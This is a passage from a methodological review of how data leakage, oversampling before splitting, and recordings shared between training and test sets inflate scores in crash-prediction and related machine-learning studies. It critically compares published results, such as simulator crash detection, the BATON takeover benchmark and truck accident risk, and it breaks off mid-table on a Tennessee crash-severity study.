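Jahan et al. (2025), in *A hybrid GA-ANN machine learning with novel DBSTLink data balancing approach*, recorded 62 people in a driving simulator under several weather conditions and obtained about 75,900 samples. Their balancing method first removes noise and some non-crash samples with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm. It then adds crash samples with SMOTE and removes samples too close to the opposite class. A neural network with automatic feature selection had an F1 of 0.70 without balancing and 0.98 with it.

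Jahan et al. state that they split the data 80:20 and then balanced the training set, which would leave the test data untouched. But they also report averages from ten-fold cross-validation, and they don't state whether they balanced each training fold separately or balanced the data before cross-validation. They also don't mention keeping each driver's samples together. With about 1,200 samples per driver, a sample-level split would put nearly every driver in both the training and test sets.

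Some of the published scores suggest that the test data were balanced. With plain SMOTE, the network had an accuracy of 0.96, a Matthews coefficient of 0.92, and a geometric mean of recall and specificity (the fraction of non-crashes left unflagged) of 0.96. A classifier that gets 96% of each class right has these scores if half the test samples are crashes. Jahan et al. give the crash share as about 3%, but also report 11.75 non-crashes per crash, which would make the share about 8%. At 8%, a classifier with an accuracy of 0.96 can have a Matthews coefficient of at most roughly 0.82. If the test data were balanced, the network's reported F1 of 0.96 would correspond to 0.79 at a crash share of 8% and 0.59 at 3%, before any correction for leakage.

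A reporting error is also possible, because the tables contain other oddities. For example, accuracy is 0.98 with random copying and 0.84 with undersampling, yet the Matthews coefficient is 0.67 with both. According to PeerJ Computer Science's *Review History*, a reviewer objected to conflicting results tables in two rounds of review. In the published comments, nobody asked about grouping by driver or resampling within folds.

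After a reviewer asked for a test on public data, Jahan et al. used the method to separate injury crashes from other crashes in real accident records and got an F1 of 0.88. They describe balancing these data before they describe the five-fold cross-validation, and they don't state whether they balanced only the training folds.

Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal*, predict injury severity in crashes of automated vehicles from reports that companies must file with NHTSA. They started with 2,295 reports, some of them about the same crash. They merged these into one record per crash and, after removing incomplete records, kept 1,477. Without the merging, two reports of the same crash could have landed on opposite sides of the split.

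Li and colleagues then set aside 30% of the crashes as a test set and generated synthetic injury crashes from the training data only. To choose a generator and a classifier, they divided the training data again and generated samples only from the larger part. They screened the synthetic crashes with several models trained on real ones, and used only those that looked credible for training. They repeated the procedure with five random splits. They don't mention keeping together crashes that involved the same operator or happened at the same place.

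Li and colleagues report far lower scores than Jahan et al. Their macro F1 over three severity classes was 0.358 without screening and 0.378 with the best of 16 screening rules. Always predicting "no injury", which is correct for 90% of the crashes, would score about 0.32. The model identified none of the test crashes with moderate or worse injuries, and the whole dataset contains only 32 such crashes. The small gain from screening may be slightly too high, because Li and colleagues compared all 16 rules on the test set and highlighted the best one. This resembles the selection that Roth measured.

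One study detects crashes in simulator recordings and the other classifies the severity of real crashes from a few recorded facts, so the gap between 0.98 and 0.378 does not measure leakage.

### Why oversampling inside the training folds is not enough

Splitting the data first and oversampling only the training folds prevents this leak. In the invented dataset, a stratified sample-level split gives each model 1,600 training windows, 160 of them crashes. The analyst adds 1,280 synthetic crash windows to balance the classes and leaves the 400 test windows unchanged. No test window then has a copy in the training set, no synthetic window is generated from a test window, and the crash share of the test fold stays at 10%.

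But each scenario still has real windows on both sides of the split, so the memorising model still has an F1 of 1.0.

SMOTE can strengthen this leakage. Suppose windows 3 and 5 of a crash are in the training set and window 4 is in the test fold. Windows 3 and 5 are likely to be near neighbours, so SMOTE may create a sample halfway between them. If the signals change smoothly, that sample will closely resemble window 4, even though SMOTE never used window 4.

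A grouped split prevents this, but it too must come before the oversampling. SMOTE often combines windows from two different crashes. The resulting sample belongs to neither scenario, so assigning scenarios to folds cannot separate it from both of the windows it came from. The analyst should therefore assign whole scenarios to folds, oversample within each training set, and test on real windows only. The same order applies to any cross-validation within the training set that is used to choose settings.

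## Experiments that put parts of one recording on both sides of the split

A grouped split takes more work than a random one and usually gives a worse score. To measure how much a sample-level split inflates results, several researchers have kept the data and the model the same and changed only whether the training and test data share recordings or other sources. None of them used crash labels. Their data come from drone radio, test flights, road images, software histories and other fields in which one source supplies many samples.

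### Recordings that carry a single label

Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, tested a random forest that distinguishes two drone models by the radio signals they exchange with their operators. The public dataset has only four recordings of each model. Every recording contains one drone, so all its segments have the same label. With segments split at random, macro F1 was 0.742. When Shulman held out one recording at a time and pooled the predictions, it was 0.455, about what guessing would give.

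The exact size of the drop is uncertain. A second analysis of the same data gave 0.739 when splitting by random segments and 0.524 when splitting by whole recordings, and Shulman doesn't explain why 0.524 differs from the earlier 0.455. The published 95% interval around 0.455 is 0.439 to 0.470, but it treats segments from the same recording as independent. With only eight recordings, the real uncertainty must be much larger.

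Shulman explains the inflation with a simple model. A segment's features are the sum of a small difference between the two drones, a signature that stays the same throughout a recording (from the location and its background interference), and random noise. If the signature is much stronger than the noise, the segments of each recording form a tight cluster, and a classifier can memorise the labels by separating the clusters. For N recordings whose signatures vary in p features, Cover's theorem gives the chance that a linear classifier can do this:

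$$C(N,p)=2^{1-N}\sum_{k=0}^{p-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

The chance is 1 when N is at most p, and it falls to one half when N reaches 2p. The formula doesn't depend on the number of segments, so cutting the eight recordings into ten times as many segments would leave them just as easy to memorise. Adding recordings would eventually make memorising harder.

Shulman simulated eight recordings per class, with 50 segments each. Each segment had 20 features, only one of which differed between the classes. The best possible accuracy on new recordings was about 65%. The table gives the random forest's balanced accuracy (the mean of the two classes' recalls).

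| Strength of the signature relative to the noise | Segments split at random | Whole recordings held out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.628 | 0.617 |
| 0.5 | 0.735 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.903 | 0.566 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.515 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.497 |

The signature raised the sample-level score and lowered the true one, because the forest learned the signatures instead of the one useful feature.

More recordings helped less than the theorem might suggest. With 32 recordings per class and a signature strength of 2, a linear classifier has less than a 0.1% chance of separating the clusters, but the random forest still scored 0.972 under a random split and 0.543 on new recordings. The theorem therefore doesn't give a safe number of recordings for a flexible model such as the random forest. Adding recordings mainly made the grouped score steadier, shrinking its margin of error from 0.13 with two recordings per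 class to 0.03 with 32.

It also predicts near-perfect memorisation of the eight real recordings, whereas the sample-level score on them was only 0.74. Shulman attributes the shortfall to the forest being nonlinear, but nonlinearity should raise the score. A more likely reason is that the real signatures are weak compared with the variation within each recording, as in the second row of the table.

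Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, found a larger drop with more recordings. They classified encrypted internet traffic by type of service, using 75 captures (recordings of network traffic), each of a single application. A neural network's macro F1 fell from 0.992 under a random split to 0.567 when they kept each capture entirely on one side of the split. A decision tree that received only the capture's identifier scored 0.983 under the random split. Part of the drop occurred because some applications had only one or two captures, so holding out captures sometimes meant holding out a whole application.

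In *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection*, Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues (2026) tested a leak detector on 15 combinations of gas and water speed in a test pipe, with one 30-second recording for each combination and leak state. Accuracy was 93.3% when the model trained on part of every recording, but 62.6% when they held out each combination in turn. The false alarm rate rose from 0.0% to 34.1%. If a crash detector were trained and tested on parts of the same recordings, recalculating F1 for a realistic share of crashes would not correct the resulting error.

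### Recordings in which the target changes

Sharing recordings between the training and test sets has a smaller effect when the quantity to predict varies within each recording. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (Shulman, 2026) tested a neural network that predicts the motion of a 27-gram quadrotor from its motor commands. Shulman set aside 26 of 106 existing flight recordings for testing and trained the network on 16,000 windows from other flights. A second version had the same number of training windows, but a quarter of them came from the 26 test flights. Everything else stayed the same, and Shulman trained each version 20 times with new random seeds.

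The position error after one second was 0.299 metres without sharing and 0.262 metres with it, a reduction of 12.1%. Shulman had decided in advance to confirm the effect only if it was at least 10% and its 95% interval excluded zero. The interval ran from 0.0735 metres lower to 0.0011 metres higher, so the effect was not confirmed. It is probably real, since sharing also lowered the error at half a second and two seconds, and for a second version of the model, with intervals that excluded zero. An earlier experiment had suggested a large effect, but its two training sets were not comparable and its validation data could include test flights.

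Recognising a flight is little help in predicting where the quadrotor will be a second later, and the clean training set already contained other flights of the same manoeuvres. The effect varied greatly between flights. Sharing made almost no difference on average for the 12 flights that followed a trefoil pattern, which made up nearly half the test set. Differences between flights accounted for 96% of the uncertainty, so additional test flights would have reduced it far more than additional training runs.

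F1 can hide the leak when labels vary within recordings. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes a classifier of network attacks trained on captures, most of which contain both attacks and harmless traffic. Its macro F1 was 88.0% under a random split and 88.4% with whole captures held out, but its recall of attacks fell from 93.5% to 80.6%. With one set of features, precision was lower under the random split (73.4%) than with captures held out (86.8%), plausibly because the model recognised captures containing attacks and flagged their harmless traffic too.

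One experiment with driving data found no inflation in scores. In *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a model misclassified 1.0% of manoeuvres when training and test data could share recordings and 0.67% when they could not. Manoeuvres differ clearly in their motion, so recognising the recording would have helped the model little.

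### Leaking test data on purpose

Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*, used Cirrus, a set of 6,285 road images in seven sequences from different places. They trained YOLOv7, a network that finds objects such as cars in images, on five sequences and tested it on the 1,790 images in the other two. They then added leakage in steps, each time replacing training images with copies of a further 10% of the test images, chosen at random, and repeated each step ten times.

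| Share of test images copied into training | F1 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.57 |
| 20% | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.72 |
| 100% | 0.79 |

The first step raised F1 by 0.08, compared with the rise of about 0.03 per step that would be expected if each copy helped only with its own original. The copied images probably also helped with others from the same sequences, many of which show almost the same view, so the larger rise likely reflects the effect of related samples as well as exact duplicates.

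Babu and colleagues propose using this response to test an existing split. The analyst leaks 10% of the test data and then 20%, and suspects earlier leakage if the score rises by less than 5% of its previous value at either step. On Cirrus, F1 rose by 16% and then 12%. On KITTI, a widely used driving dataset that they divided by image number, it rose by less than 1% each time, from 0.839 to 0.842 and then 0.850. An independent check of visual similarity supported the suspicion of leakage in KITTI, which had about 27,000 closely matching pairs of training and test images, compared with 47 in Cirrus.

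The 5% threshold is less convincing than the KITTI result. Babu and colleagues derived it from one clean split and tested it on one leaky split, but never tested it on a clean split with a high starting score. A model that already does well has little room to improve, and an inflexible model can't exploit copies of test data in its training set. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026), copying 20% of the test rows into training raised the ROC area by 2.55 percentage points for random forests and 0.65 for logistic regression, averaged over eight datasets with ordinary random splits. Datasets with a ROC area near 1 had almost no room for inflation. A 5% rule applied to these scores would have flagged most of the splits as suspicious, although their rows were supposedly independent.

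A large response is therefore good evidence that the split was not already saturated with leakage, while a small one has several possible explanations. The test is most useful when a dataset has lost the labels that identify which samples belong together. If those labels exist, comparing the score with that of a grouped split is simpler. In *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), an interview study, several practitioners traced leakage in their own work to random splits, such as one that pooled images from different vehicles and assigned 70% to training.

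### Making the split stricter

An analyst can also look for leakage by separating the training and test data more and more strictly. Gurov (2026) did this in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, using the histories of 120 software projects. The model combined many small decision trees to predict how soon programmers would remove a line of code, either with its whole file or in a large edit. Gurov scored the model by concordance, the share of pairs of lines that it ranked in the right order. Guessing gives a concordance of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

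Concordance was 0.83 when Gurov assigned whole files to training or test. It was about 0.75 with whole commits (sets of changes that a programmer saves together) or whole directories, and 0.72 when the model trained on older lines and was tested on newer ones. Splitting by file can still put lines from one commit on both sides, because a commit often adds lines to several files. When programmers later delete lines from one commit, they delete two thirds of them together.

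Gurov first suspected that the leak came from lines deleted at the same time. But keeping each mass deletion on one side of the split lowered concordance only to 0.77, so the lines' common origin mattered more. The results for small local edits support this explanation. Programmers tend to edit lines more individually than they delete them, and the drop from a file split to a forward test was only about 0.06 for these edits, compared with 0.11 for deletions.

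A split by repository, which holds out whole projects, gave the lowest concordance of all. Gurov points out that this split measures something different, which is how well the model transfers to projects outside its training data. A team that wants predictions for its own project can train on that project's past, so the strictest split is not necessarily the right one. A further drop in the score may only mean that the task has changed.

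Subramanian (2026), in *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation*, added a control to this kind of test. The models forecast the next fraction of a second in 306 recordings of the forces under the feet of 165 people as they walked. The table gives the squared error relative to the signal's variance, so lower is better.

| Model | Random windows | Same recordings, no overlap | New people |
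|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, a recurrent neural network | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.196 |
| Transformer | 0.144 | 0.160 | 0.176 |
| Simple neural network | 0.146 | 0.157 | 0.176 |
| Linear model | 0.217 | 0.225 | 0.246 |
| Repeat the last value | 2.92 | 2.92 | 2.93 |

The last row is a control that repeats the last value. It involves no training, so leakage can't help it, and its similar error on the three sets of test data suggests that they were about equally hard. For the GRU, preventing overlap between windows removed less than a quarter of the inflation. Among 54 people with several recordings, training on a different recording of the same person lowered the GRU's error from 0.218 to 0.156, so keeping each recording on one side of the split would still have left some leakage. Using the random split to choose a model would also have led to the wrong choice, since the GRU ranked first on random windows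 but behind both other neural networks on new people.

Detecting a small difference between splits requires many repetitions. *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026) reports an average ROC area of 0.913 with image patches split at random and 0.903 with whole scenes held out. Five random divisions of the data were too few to establish a consistent difference, so the researchers ran 30.

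### Why the effects differ in size

The studies use different scores, so the last column of the next table gives a rough common measure, the share of the error that disappears when training and test data share groups. For F1, accuracy and concordance, the error is the distance from a perfect score.

| Task and source | Groups | Model | Score | Shared | Separate | Error hidden by sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
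| Type of service, Sharma and colleagues | 75 captures | Neural network | Macro F1 | 0.992 | 0.567 | 98% |
| Pipeline leaks, Suleiman and colleagues | 15 flow conditions | Decision trees | Accuracy | 93.3% | 62.6% | 82% |
| Drone type, Shulman | 8 recordings | Random forest | Macro F1 | 0.742 | 0.455 | 53% |
| Walking, Subramanian | 165 people | GRU | Relative error | 0.123 | 0.196 | 37% |
| Removal of code, Gurov | Commits in 120 projects | Decision trees | Concordance | 0.83 | 0.75 | 32% |
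| Road images, 10% copied, Babu and colleagues | 7 sequences | YOLOv7 | F1 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 16% |
| Quadrotor motion, Shulman | 106 flights | Neural network | Position error | 0.262 m | 0.299 m | 12% |

In the top three rows, every recording has a single label. This fits the earlier argument that recognising a source helps only if the source predicts the label, but the studies differ in so many ways that the order of the rows is weak evidence. Gurov's comparison of removal with local revision is better evidence because the data and features are the same. Activity recognition also fits the argument, since knowing who is moving doesn't reveal what they are doing. *A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.967 under a random split and 0.935 when no person appears in both the training and test data.

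Large groups alone don't inflate scores. Sharma and colleagues also classified traffic from a national network, with 7,200 samples from each of 28 days. Keeping each day's samples on one side of the split changed macro F1 from 0.781 to 0.780, because traffic on one day was no more alike than traffic on different days. Holding out whole servers lowered it to 0.588. Sharma and colleagues recommend finding the right group in advance by training a decision tree on one identifier at a time, such as the day or the server. A high score under a random split means that the identifier predicts the label, but the real model may not be able to recover the identifier from its features, so the analyst still has to compare the model's scores under random and grouped splits.

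When a dataset has few groups, a model can memorise them more easily and its score on unseen groups is unstable. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) reports an extreme case in diagnosing bearing faults. Accuracy was almost 100% when overlapping windows could fall on both sides of the split. When the researchers kept each of 44 continuous chunks on one side, accuracy averaged 30%, compared with 25% for guessing, and ranged from 20% to 60% depending on the random seed.

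The effect of model flexibility is clearest within single studies. Leakage made the GRU's measured error 37% lower than its error on new people, but the linear model's only 12% lower. Roth found that duplicated test rows inflated ROC area more for an unrestricted decision tree than for logistic regression. The difference was 0.011 when 5% of test rows were duplicates and 0.064 when 30% were.

### What carries over to crash classifiers

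Shared recordings cause leakage only if the features identify the recording, which driving signals can do very well. *TEMPEST* (2026) compares four models that identify drivers from vehicle data. All four were about 99.9% accurate under a random split, but between 33% and 91% accurate when trained on earlier data and tested on later data. The signals evidently identify the moment or trip much more reliably than the driver. Background conditions can identify a session too. In *Environmental sensor readings in two crop disease image datasets identify the session* (2026), a plant disease classifier given only environmental readings had a macro F1 of 0.885 under a random split and 0.653 when related images stayed on the same side of the split. Weather, light and time of day could have the same effect in crash data.

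A crash dataset in which every window of a dangerous scenario carries the crash label resembles the drone recordings and has a high risk of severely inflated scores. The motorcycle rides of Shevtekar and colleagues contain both collision and ordinary windows, which makes them more like the network captures. Randomly splitting data like these rides might raise recall and lower precision, so analysts should compare recall, the false positive rate and F1 between splits.

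The effect of leakage probably also depends on the difficulty of the task. A detector that recognises the jolt of a severe impact may gain little from leakage, like the manoeuvre classifier. Predicting a crash several seconds ahead is harder, so leakage can hide more error. Most of these experiments had dozens to thousands of samples per group, so they are weak evidence about injury records, where one crash supplies only a few rows.

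None of the percentages can serve as a correction factor for a published crash score. A researcher could measure the effect on crash scores directly by following Shulman's quadrotor design. The researcher would fix a set of test crashes, train one model without them, and train a second after replacing some of the crash windows in the training set with crash windows from the test crashes, which would keep the crash share constant. The researcher should repeat this with many sets of test crashes, since the choice of recordings mattered far more than the random seed in the quadrotor study.

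## Driving studies that hold out whole drivers or places

Hébert, Marineau and colleagues (2020), in *Can we Estimate Truck Accident Risk from Telemetric Data using Machine Learning?*, used real accident labels and never divided a driver's data between the training and test sets. Their cross-validation result was still far too optimistic, for a reason unrelated to shared drivers.

### Accident risk among truck drivers

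A haulage company in Quebec gave Hébert and colleagues 18 months of vehicle data from 1,141 drivers, along with its records of 1,434 accidents. About half the drivers had at least one accident. Most accidents were minor and happened at low speed, for example while reversing.

Each sample combined 60 separate hours of one person's driving. The models received six signals: acceleration in three directions, accelerator pedal position, engine torque, and the torque of the retarder (an auxiliary brake). A sample was positive if the driver had an accident within the following year.

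Under a random split, a model could label such samples correctly by identifying the driver from the truck's movements, because most of a driver's samples share one label. They are all negative if the driver never had an accident, and nearly all positive if the accident came near the end of the 18 months. Hébert and colleagues therefore rejected a random split. They held out about 30% of the samples, from drivers who appeared nowhere else, and ran driver-grouped cross-validation on the rest.

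They tried a random forest on automatically selected features and a convolutional neural network on the signals themselves. In cross-validation the forest had an average ROC area of 58% and the network 65%, where guessing gives 50%. On the test drivers both had 43%. The standard deviation between folds was 9 points for the forest and 7 for the network. (The discussion in the paper swaps these two figures.)

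Shared drivers can't explain the drop, because both the folds and the test set kept drivers apart. Hébert and colleagues mainly suspect repeated tuning on the same validation data. They had used it to choose the length of the windows, the number of windows per sample, the period before an accident that counts as dangerous, the six signals out of 27, and the design of the network. They had also used it to choose which accidents to count, keeping 11 of 30 types according to how well the models predicted them. That last choice seems especially risky, since some types will have looked predictable by luck among those particular drivers. Choosing among only ten configurations was enough to inflate the scores in Roth's experiments, and this study involved many more choices. (Nested cross-validation, which repeats the tuning inside each training set, is the usual remedy.)

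Chance may also have contributed. With five folds, the test set was about twice the size of a fold, so its score would be expected to vary by roughly 5 or 6 points. A ROC area of 43% is therefore compatible with guessing. Chance could explain much of the forest's 15-point drop but is unlikely to explain all of the network's 22-point drop.

A grouped split also doesn't stop a model from learning to recognise drivers. The network gave most test drivers nearly the same risk at every date, although it had no information about who was driving. Each driver's risk may in fact be stable, but Hébert and colleagues point out that a network can score almost perfectly on the training data just by recognising drivers, and that it would then give a new driver the risk of whichever training driver they resemble. They suggest collecting data from more drivers, or training on tasks that each contain only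 one driver, so that recognising the driver doesn't help.

### How recognisable drivers are

In *DriveDNA*, Wang, Li and Zhou (2026) used 975 hours of driving by 465 people to measure how easily a model can identify drivers. Their networks received five minutes of driving from people outside the training data and had to recognise the same people on other trips. The area under the ROC curve was 0.935 with vehicle signals and 0.937 with video from the front camera.

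Part of this came from the car and the road. For pairs of windows from the same vehicle model and similar driving conditions, the ROC area fell to 0.811 for vehicle signals and 0.675 for video. When only the vehicle model was matched, video did better than before, at 0.962, probably because people mostly drive in their own areas and the network recognised places. The video features identified the route 347 times as often as chance, and the vehicle signals 197 times as often.

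A crash model with the same inputs could use any of these cues. Most people in such datasets drive one car on a few familiar roads, so holding out drivers usually holds out their cars and routes as well. A lower score on new drivers therefore doesn't show whether the model relied on the driver, the car or the route.

### New and known drivers in BATON

A team including some of the same researchers directly compared new drivers with known ones. In *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the preceding five seconds to predict when a driver will switch driving assistance on, or take control back from it, within the next three seconds. The benchmark has 162 hours of driving by 150 people and about 1,800 events of each kind, which need not involve danger.

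The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for boosted decision trees and a GRU, the type of recurrent network also used in the walking study.

| Task | Model | Known drivers, later driving | New drivers | New vehicle models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching assistance on | Boosted trees | 0.454 | 0.236 | 0.360 |
| Switching assistance on | GRU | 0.351 | 0.202 | 0.337 |
| Taking back control | Boosted trees | 0.532 | 0.479 | 0.443 |
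| Taking back control | GRU | 0.414 | 0.280 | 0.436 |

The trees' score for switching assistance on was about half as high for new drivers as for known ones. Their score for taking back control was only 0.05 lower for new drivers, although the GRU's was 0.13 lower. A plausible explanation is that people switch assistance on out of habit, which varies from person to person, whereas taking back control usually begins with braking or steering, which looks much the same for everyone. The score for known drivers is the relevant one for a system that will serve the same people, so it isn't necessarily inflated.

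The scores for new vehicle models are a reason to be cautious about these gaps. All but four of the 150 people recorded only one vehicle model, so holding out vehicle models also holds out nearly all of their drivers, and one would expect scores no higher than for new drivers. Yet for switching on, the trees scored 0.360 on new vehicle models and 0.236 on new drivers, and the GRU predicted takeovers better on new vehicle models than on known drivers. The result evidently depends a lot on who is in the test set. Five people supplied 31% of the driving, while the median driver supplied 25 minutes.

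The test sets may also differ in their share of positives, and a higher share raises the area under the precision-recall curve. Wang and colleagues give this share only for new drivers, where it is 15% for switching on and 12% for taking back control.

BATON also includes a random split, but Wang and colleagues report no scores for it in the main text or the appendix. Their results therefore don't show how much a random split would inflate scores on this benchmark. The split files and code are public, so anyone with the computing time could measure the difference.

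The appendix does show a different kind of leakage, which the driver-grouped split did nothing to prevent. With four extra variables from the assistance system among the inputs, the trees scored 0.631 for switching on and 0.653 for taking back control, compared with 0.236 and 0.479 without them. Two of the four are the flags that define whether assistance is on, and therefore define the label. They mean the same thing in every car, so a model can exploit them on new drivers just as well. (The higher scores also appear in an earlier version of the benchmark with 127 drivers, so changes in the data may explain part of the difference.)

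### Scores per window and per event

Wang and colleagues also computed event-level scores. They divided the time outside events into three-second bins and gave each event and each bin the highest score of any window in it. For new drivers, the trees' area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.236 to 0.103 for switching on and from 0.479 to 0.380 for taking back control.

The window-level and event-level scores have different baselines, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much the window-level scores were inflated. A takeover fills about six positive windows, which start half a second apart, but counts as one event. Negative windows start two seconds apart, so about three of them become two bins. Positives therefore fall from 12% of windows to about 3% of events and bins, and guessing would score 0.03 instead of 0.12. Relative to guessing, the event-level score for takeovers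 is better than the window-level score.

A score at a fixed false alarm rate is easier to interpret. With the threshold set to allow one false alarm per hour of driving, the trees detected 28% of takeovers by new drivers. Allowing two false alarms per hour raised this to only 30%. The best model for switching on detected 7% at one false alarm per hour.

The takeover test set has 217 events in about 16 hours. At a recall of 28%, the detector would find 61 of them and raise 16 false alarms, for a precision of 79% and an event-level F1 of 0.41. The precision is this high only because there were more than 13 takeovers an hour. The SHRP 2 crash rate is one per 17,000 miles, or about one every 570 hours at 30 miles an hour. At that rate, a crash detector with the same recall and as many false alarms per hour would raise about 2,000 false alarms for every crash it detected.

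The pooled score also hides a large difference between kinds of takeover. The event-level area was 0.72 when drivers took back only the steering, but 0.05 when they took back steering and speed at once, the case Wang and colleagues consider most relevant to safety.

Even the 28% mostly reflects takeovers that had already begun. In 92.5% of cases, the driver visibly braked, accelerated or steered during the last three seconds before the assistance switched off. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the six signals that record these actions and every positive window that ended less than a second before the action began. This left 92 takeovers, with 3.5% of windows positive. The trees then had a window-level area of 0.056, barely better than guessing. At one false alarm per hour, they detected none of the 92 takeovers, or two if they also received posture measurements.

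A model meant to predict crashes can have the same problem. If its positive windows run up to the impact, many of them contain the driver's emergency braking, and a high score may only mean that the model detects braking. Testing on held-out drivers doesn't fix this, because nearly everyone brakes before a collision they can see coming.

### Roads that appear in both training and test data

Different drivers can use the same roads, so a split by driver can still put the same places in both the training and test sets. This matters in online mapping, where a neural network draws the lanes and road edges around a car from its sensors instead of relying on a stored map. Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, point out that training and test roads overlap in the datasets for this task. A network can then do well by recognising a location and reproducing the map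 it memorised there, without being able to map an unfamiliar road.

A crash model with camera images or coordinates could similarly memorise which junctions had crashes. This would help it predict risk on the same roads, but its results there would be little evidence of how well it would perform in another city. The problem is less likely with a detector that receives only a few seconds of acceleration data, although it may still recognise a particular pothole or speed bump.

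Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction*, held out whole recording locations so that no road appeared in both the training and test data. Their model predicts whether a vehicle will change lanes to the left, to the right or not at all. They used two sets of vehicle movements filmed by drones, highD from straight stretches of motorway and exiD from entries and exits. They trained on four locations from each set and tested on two others for highD and three others for exiD.

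When predicting up to three seconds ahead, the best model had a macro F1 of 0.887 on the straight stretches and 0.853 at entries and exits. Its accuracy was 0.992 and 0.876, respectively. Accuracy was so high on the straight stretches because vehicles there rarely change lanes. F1 for changes to the left was only 0.825.

These scores show that a model can do well on new roads when the target is a visible movement. They don't measure leakage, because Shi and colleagues didn't test the same model with a random split. Each dataset also has only two or three test locations, and Shi and colleagues didn't report how much the scores varied between them, so it is unclear how much the scores would change elsewhere.

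Shi and colleagues used a less strict split for tuning than for the final test. They describe the validation set as 20% of the samples from the training locations, so windows from the same vehicle could be in both the training and validation sets. This can't directly raise the final score, but it may have led them to choose settings that favour memorisation. At entries and exits, a Transformer trained on raw movements scored 0.652, compared with 0.782 for boosted trees with hand-made features. Shi and colleagues reasonably attribute this to weak early cues, but poorly chosen settings could have had the same effect.

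### An F1 above 0.90 for new drivers

Kalantari, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Is Too Much?*, report some of the highest F1 scores for drivers outside the training data. They used recordings of Belgian drivers, 39 of whom completed all phases of the study, and classified five-second windows as risky or normal. One definition of risk was harsh braking, acceleration or cornering, and the other was following another vehicle too closely at speed. To prevent leakage, they put only new drivers in each of the five test folds and tuned the classifiers within the training data, leaving a six-second gap around each validation block.

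The table compares their scores with the baseline scores from flagging every window. For the single split, the baselines are calculated from the reported precision, recall and accuracy. For cross-validation, they are calculated from the reported F1 and accuracy, and are approximate because those scores are averages.

| Definition of risk | Model | F1, single split | F1, cross-validation | Matthews coefficient, cross-validation |
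|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh events | Random forest | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Harsh events | Boosted trees | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Harsh events | Neural network | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| Harsh events | Flag everything | 0.90 | about 0.95 | 0 by convention |
| Close following | All three models | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.82 to 0.84 |
| Close following | Flag everything | 0.35 | below 0.2 | 0 by convention |

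For harsh events, an F1 above 0.90 is not impressive on these data, because labelling every window positive would score about as high. Judging from the scores, about 82% of the windows were positive in the single split and about 90% in cross-validation. Only the neural network beat that baseline on the single split, and probably none of the models did in cross-validation.

On the single split, the network flagged 98% of the risky windows but also about 71% of the normal ones. The random forest flagged 86% of the risky windows and 38% of the normal ones. If only 10% of windows were risky, the same rates would give an F1 of 0.23 for the network and 0.32 for the forest, so the forest would rank first.

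Such a high share of positives is hard to reconcile with the description of harsh events as rare, but the labelling method may explain it. Kalantari and colleagues labelled a window positive if the proportion of time with harsh events exceeded a threshold. During tuning, they lowered this threshold whenever the harmonic mean of accuracy and F1 fell below its best value so far, and a lower threshold makes more windows positive. As the share of positive windows grows, a classifier that flags every window gets higher accuracy and a higher F1. The tuning may therefore have moved the definition of risk towards one that makes high scores easy to achieve.

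The labels also overlap with the model's input. A window counts as harsh if the threshold is exceeded in the five seconds that the model sees or in the following two. Much of the task is therefore to detect harsh driving that is already in the input. The list of variables marks harsh braking and harsh cornering as both targets and predictors, and harsh acceleration as a predictor. Kalantari and colleagues don't state whether these variables stayed in the final model for harsh events. The variables were probably dropped or had little influence, because a model with all three could apply most of the labelling rule and should have a Matthews coefficient far above 0.4.

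The overlap between label and predictors is more serious for close following. The label combines the time gap to the vehicle ahead with the mean speed, both measured over the same five seconds. The predictors include speed and another measurement of the time gap, from the car's camera system. A model can get most of these labels right by learning the formula that produced them. Kalantari and colleagues conclude from the higher Matthews coefficient that close following is the more stable indicator of risk, but the coefficient could equally be higher because this label is easier to reconstruct from the inputs.

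A split by driver can't reveal this problem, because the formula is the same for every driver. One test would be to compute the labels only from the two future seconds and drop every window in which the risky behaviour has already begun, much as Wang and colleagues did for takeovers. Finding out whether the resulting score has any bearing on crashes would still require data with real crashes.

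## What published crash studies report and how common the errors are

*Adapting a Large Language Model Crash-Severity Pipeline to Tennessee* reports two experiments in which the same kind of model had F1 scores of 17.4% and 65.9% for fatal crashes. Both experiments used the state's records of 624,392 crashes over three years, of which 3,288 (0.53%) were fatal. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, so the researchers turned each crash record into a written description and trained the model to reply with one of five severity levels.

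### Two test sets from one state

The researchers drew one random sample of 20,000 crashes. They drew another with 3,288 crashes of each severity, so that a fifth were fatal. They split each sample 70:15:15 into training, validation and test sets and trained a separate model for each sample.

| | Random sample | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in the test set | 3,000 | 2,465 |
| Fatal crashes in the test set | 10 | 493 |
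| F1, no apparent injury | 92.4% | 76.3% |
| F1, serious injury | 36.4% | 46.4% |
| F1, fatal | 17.4% | 65.9% |
| Macro F1 | 46.8% | 57.7% |
| Weighted F1 | 81.8% | 57.7% |

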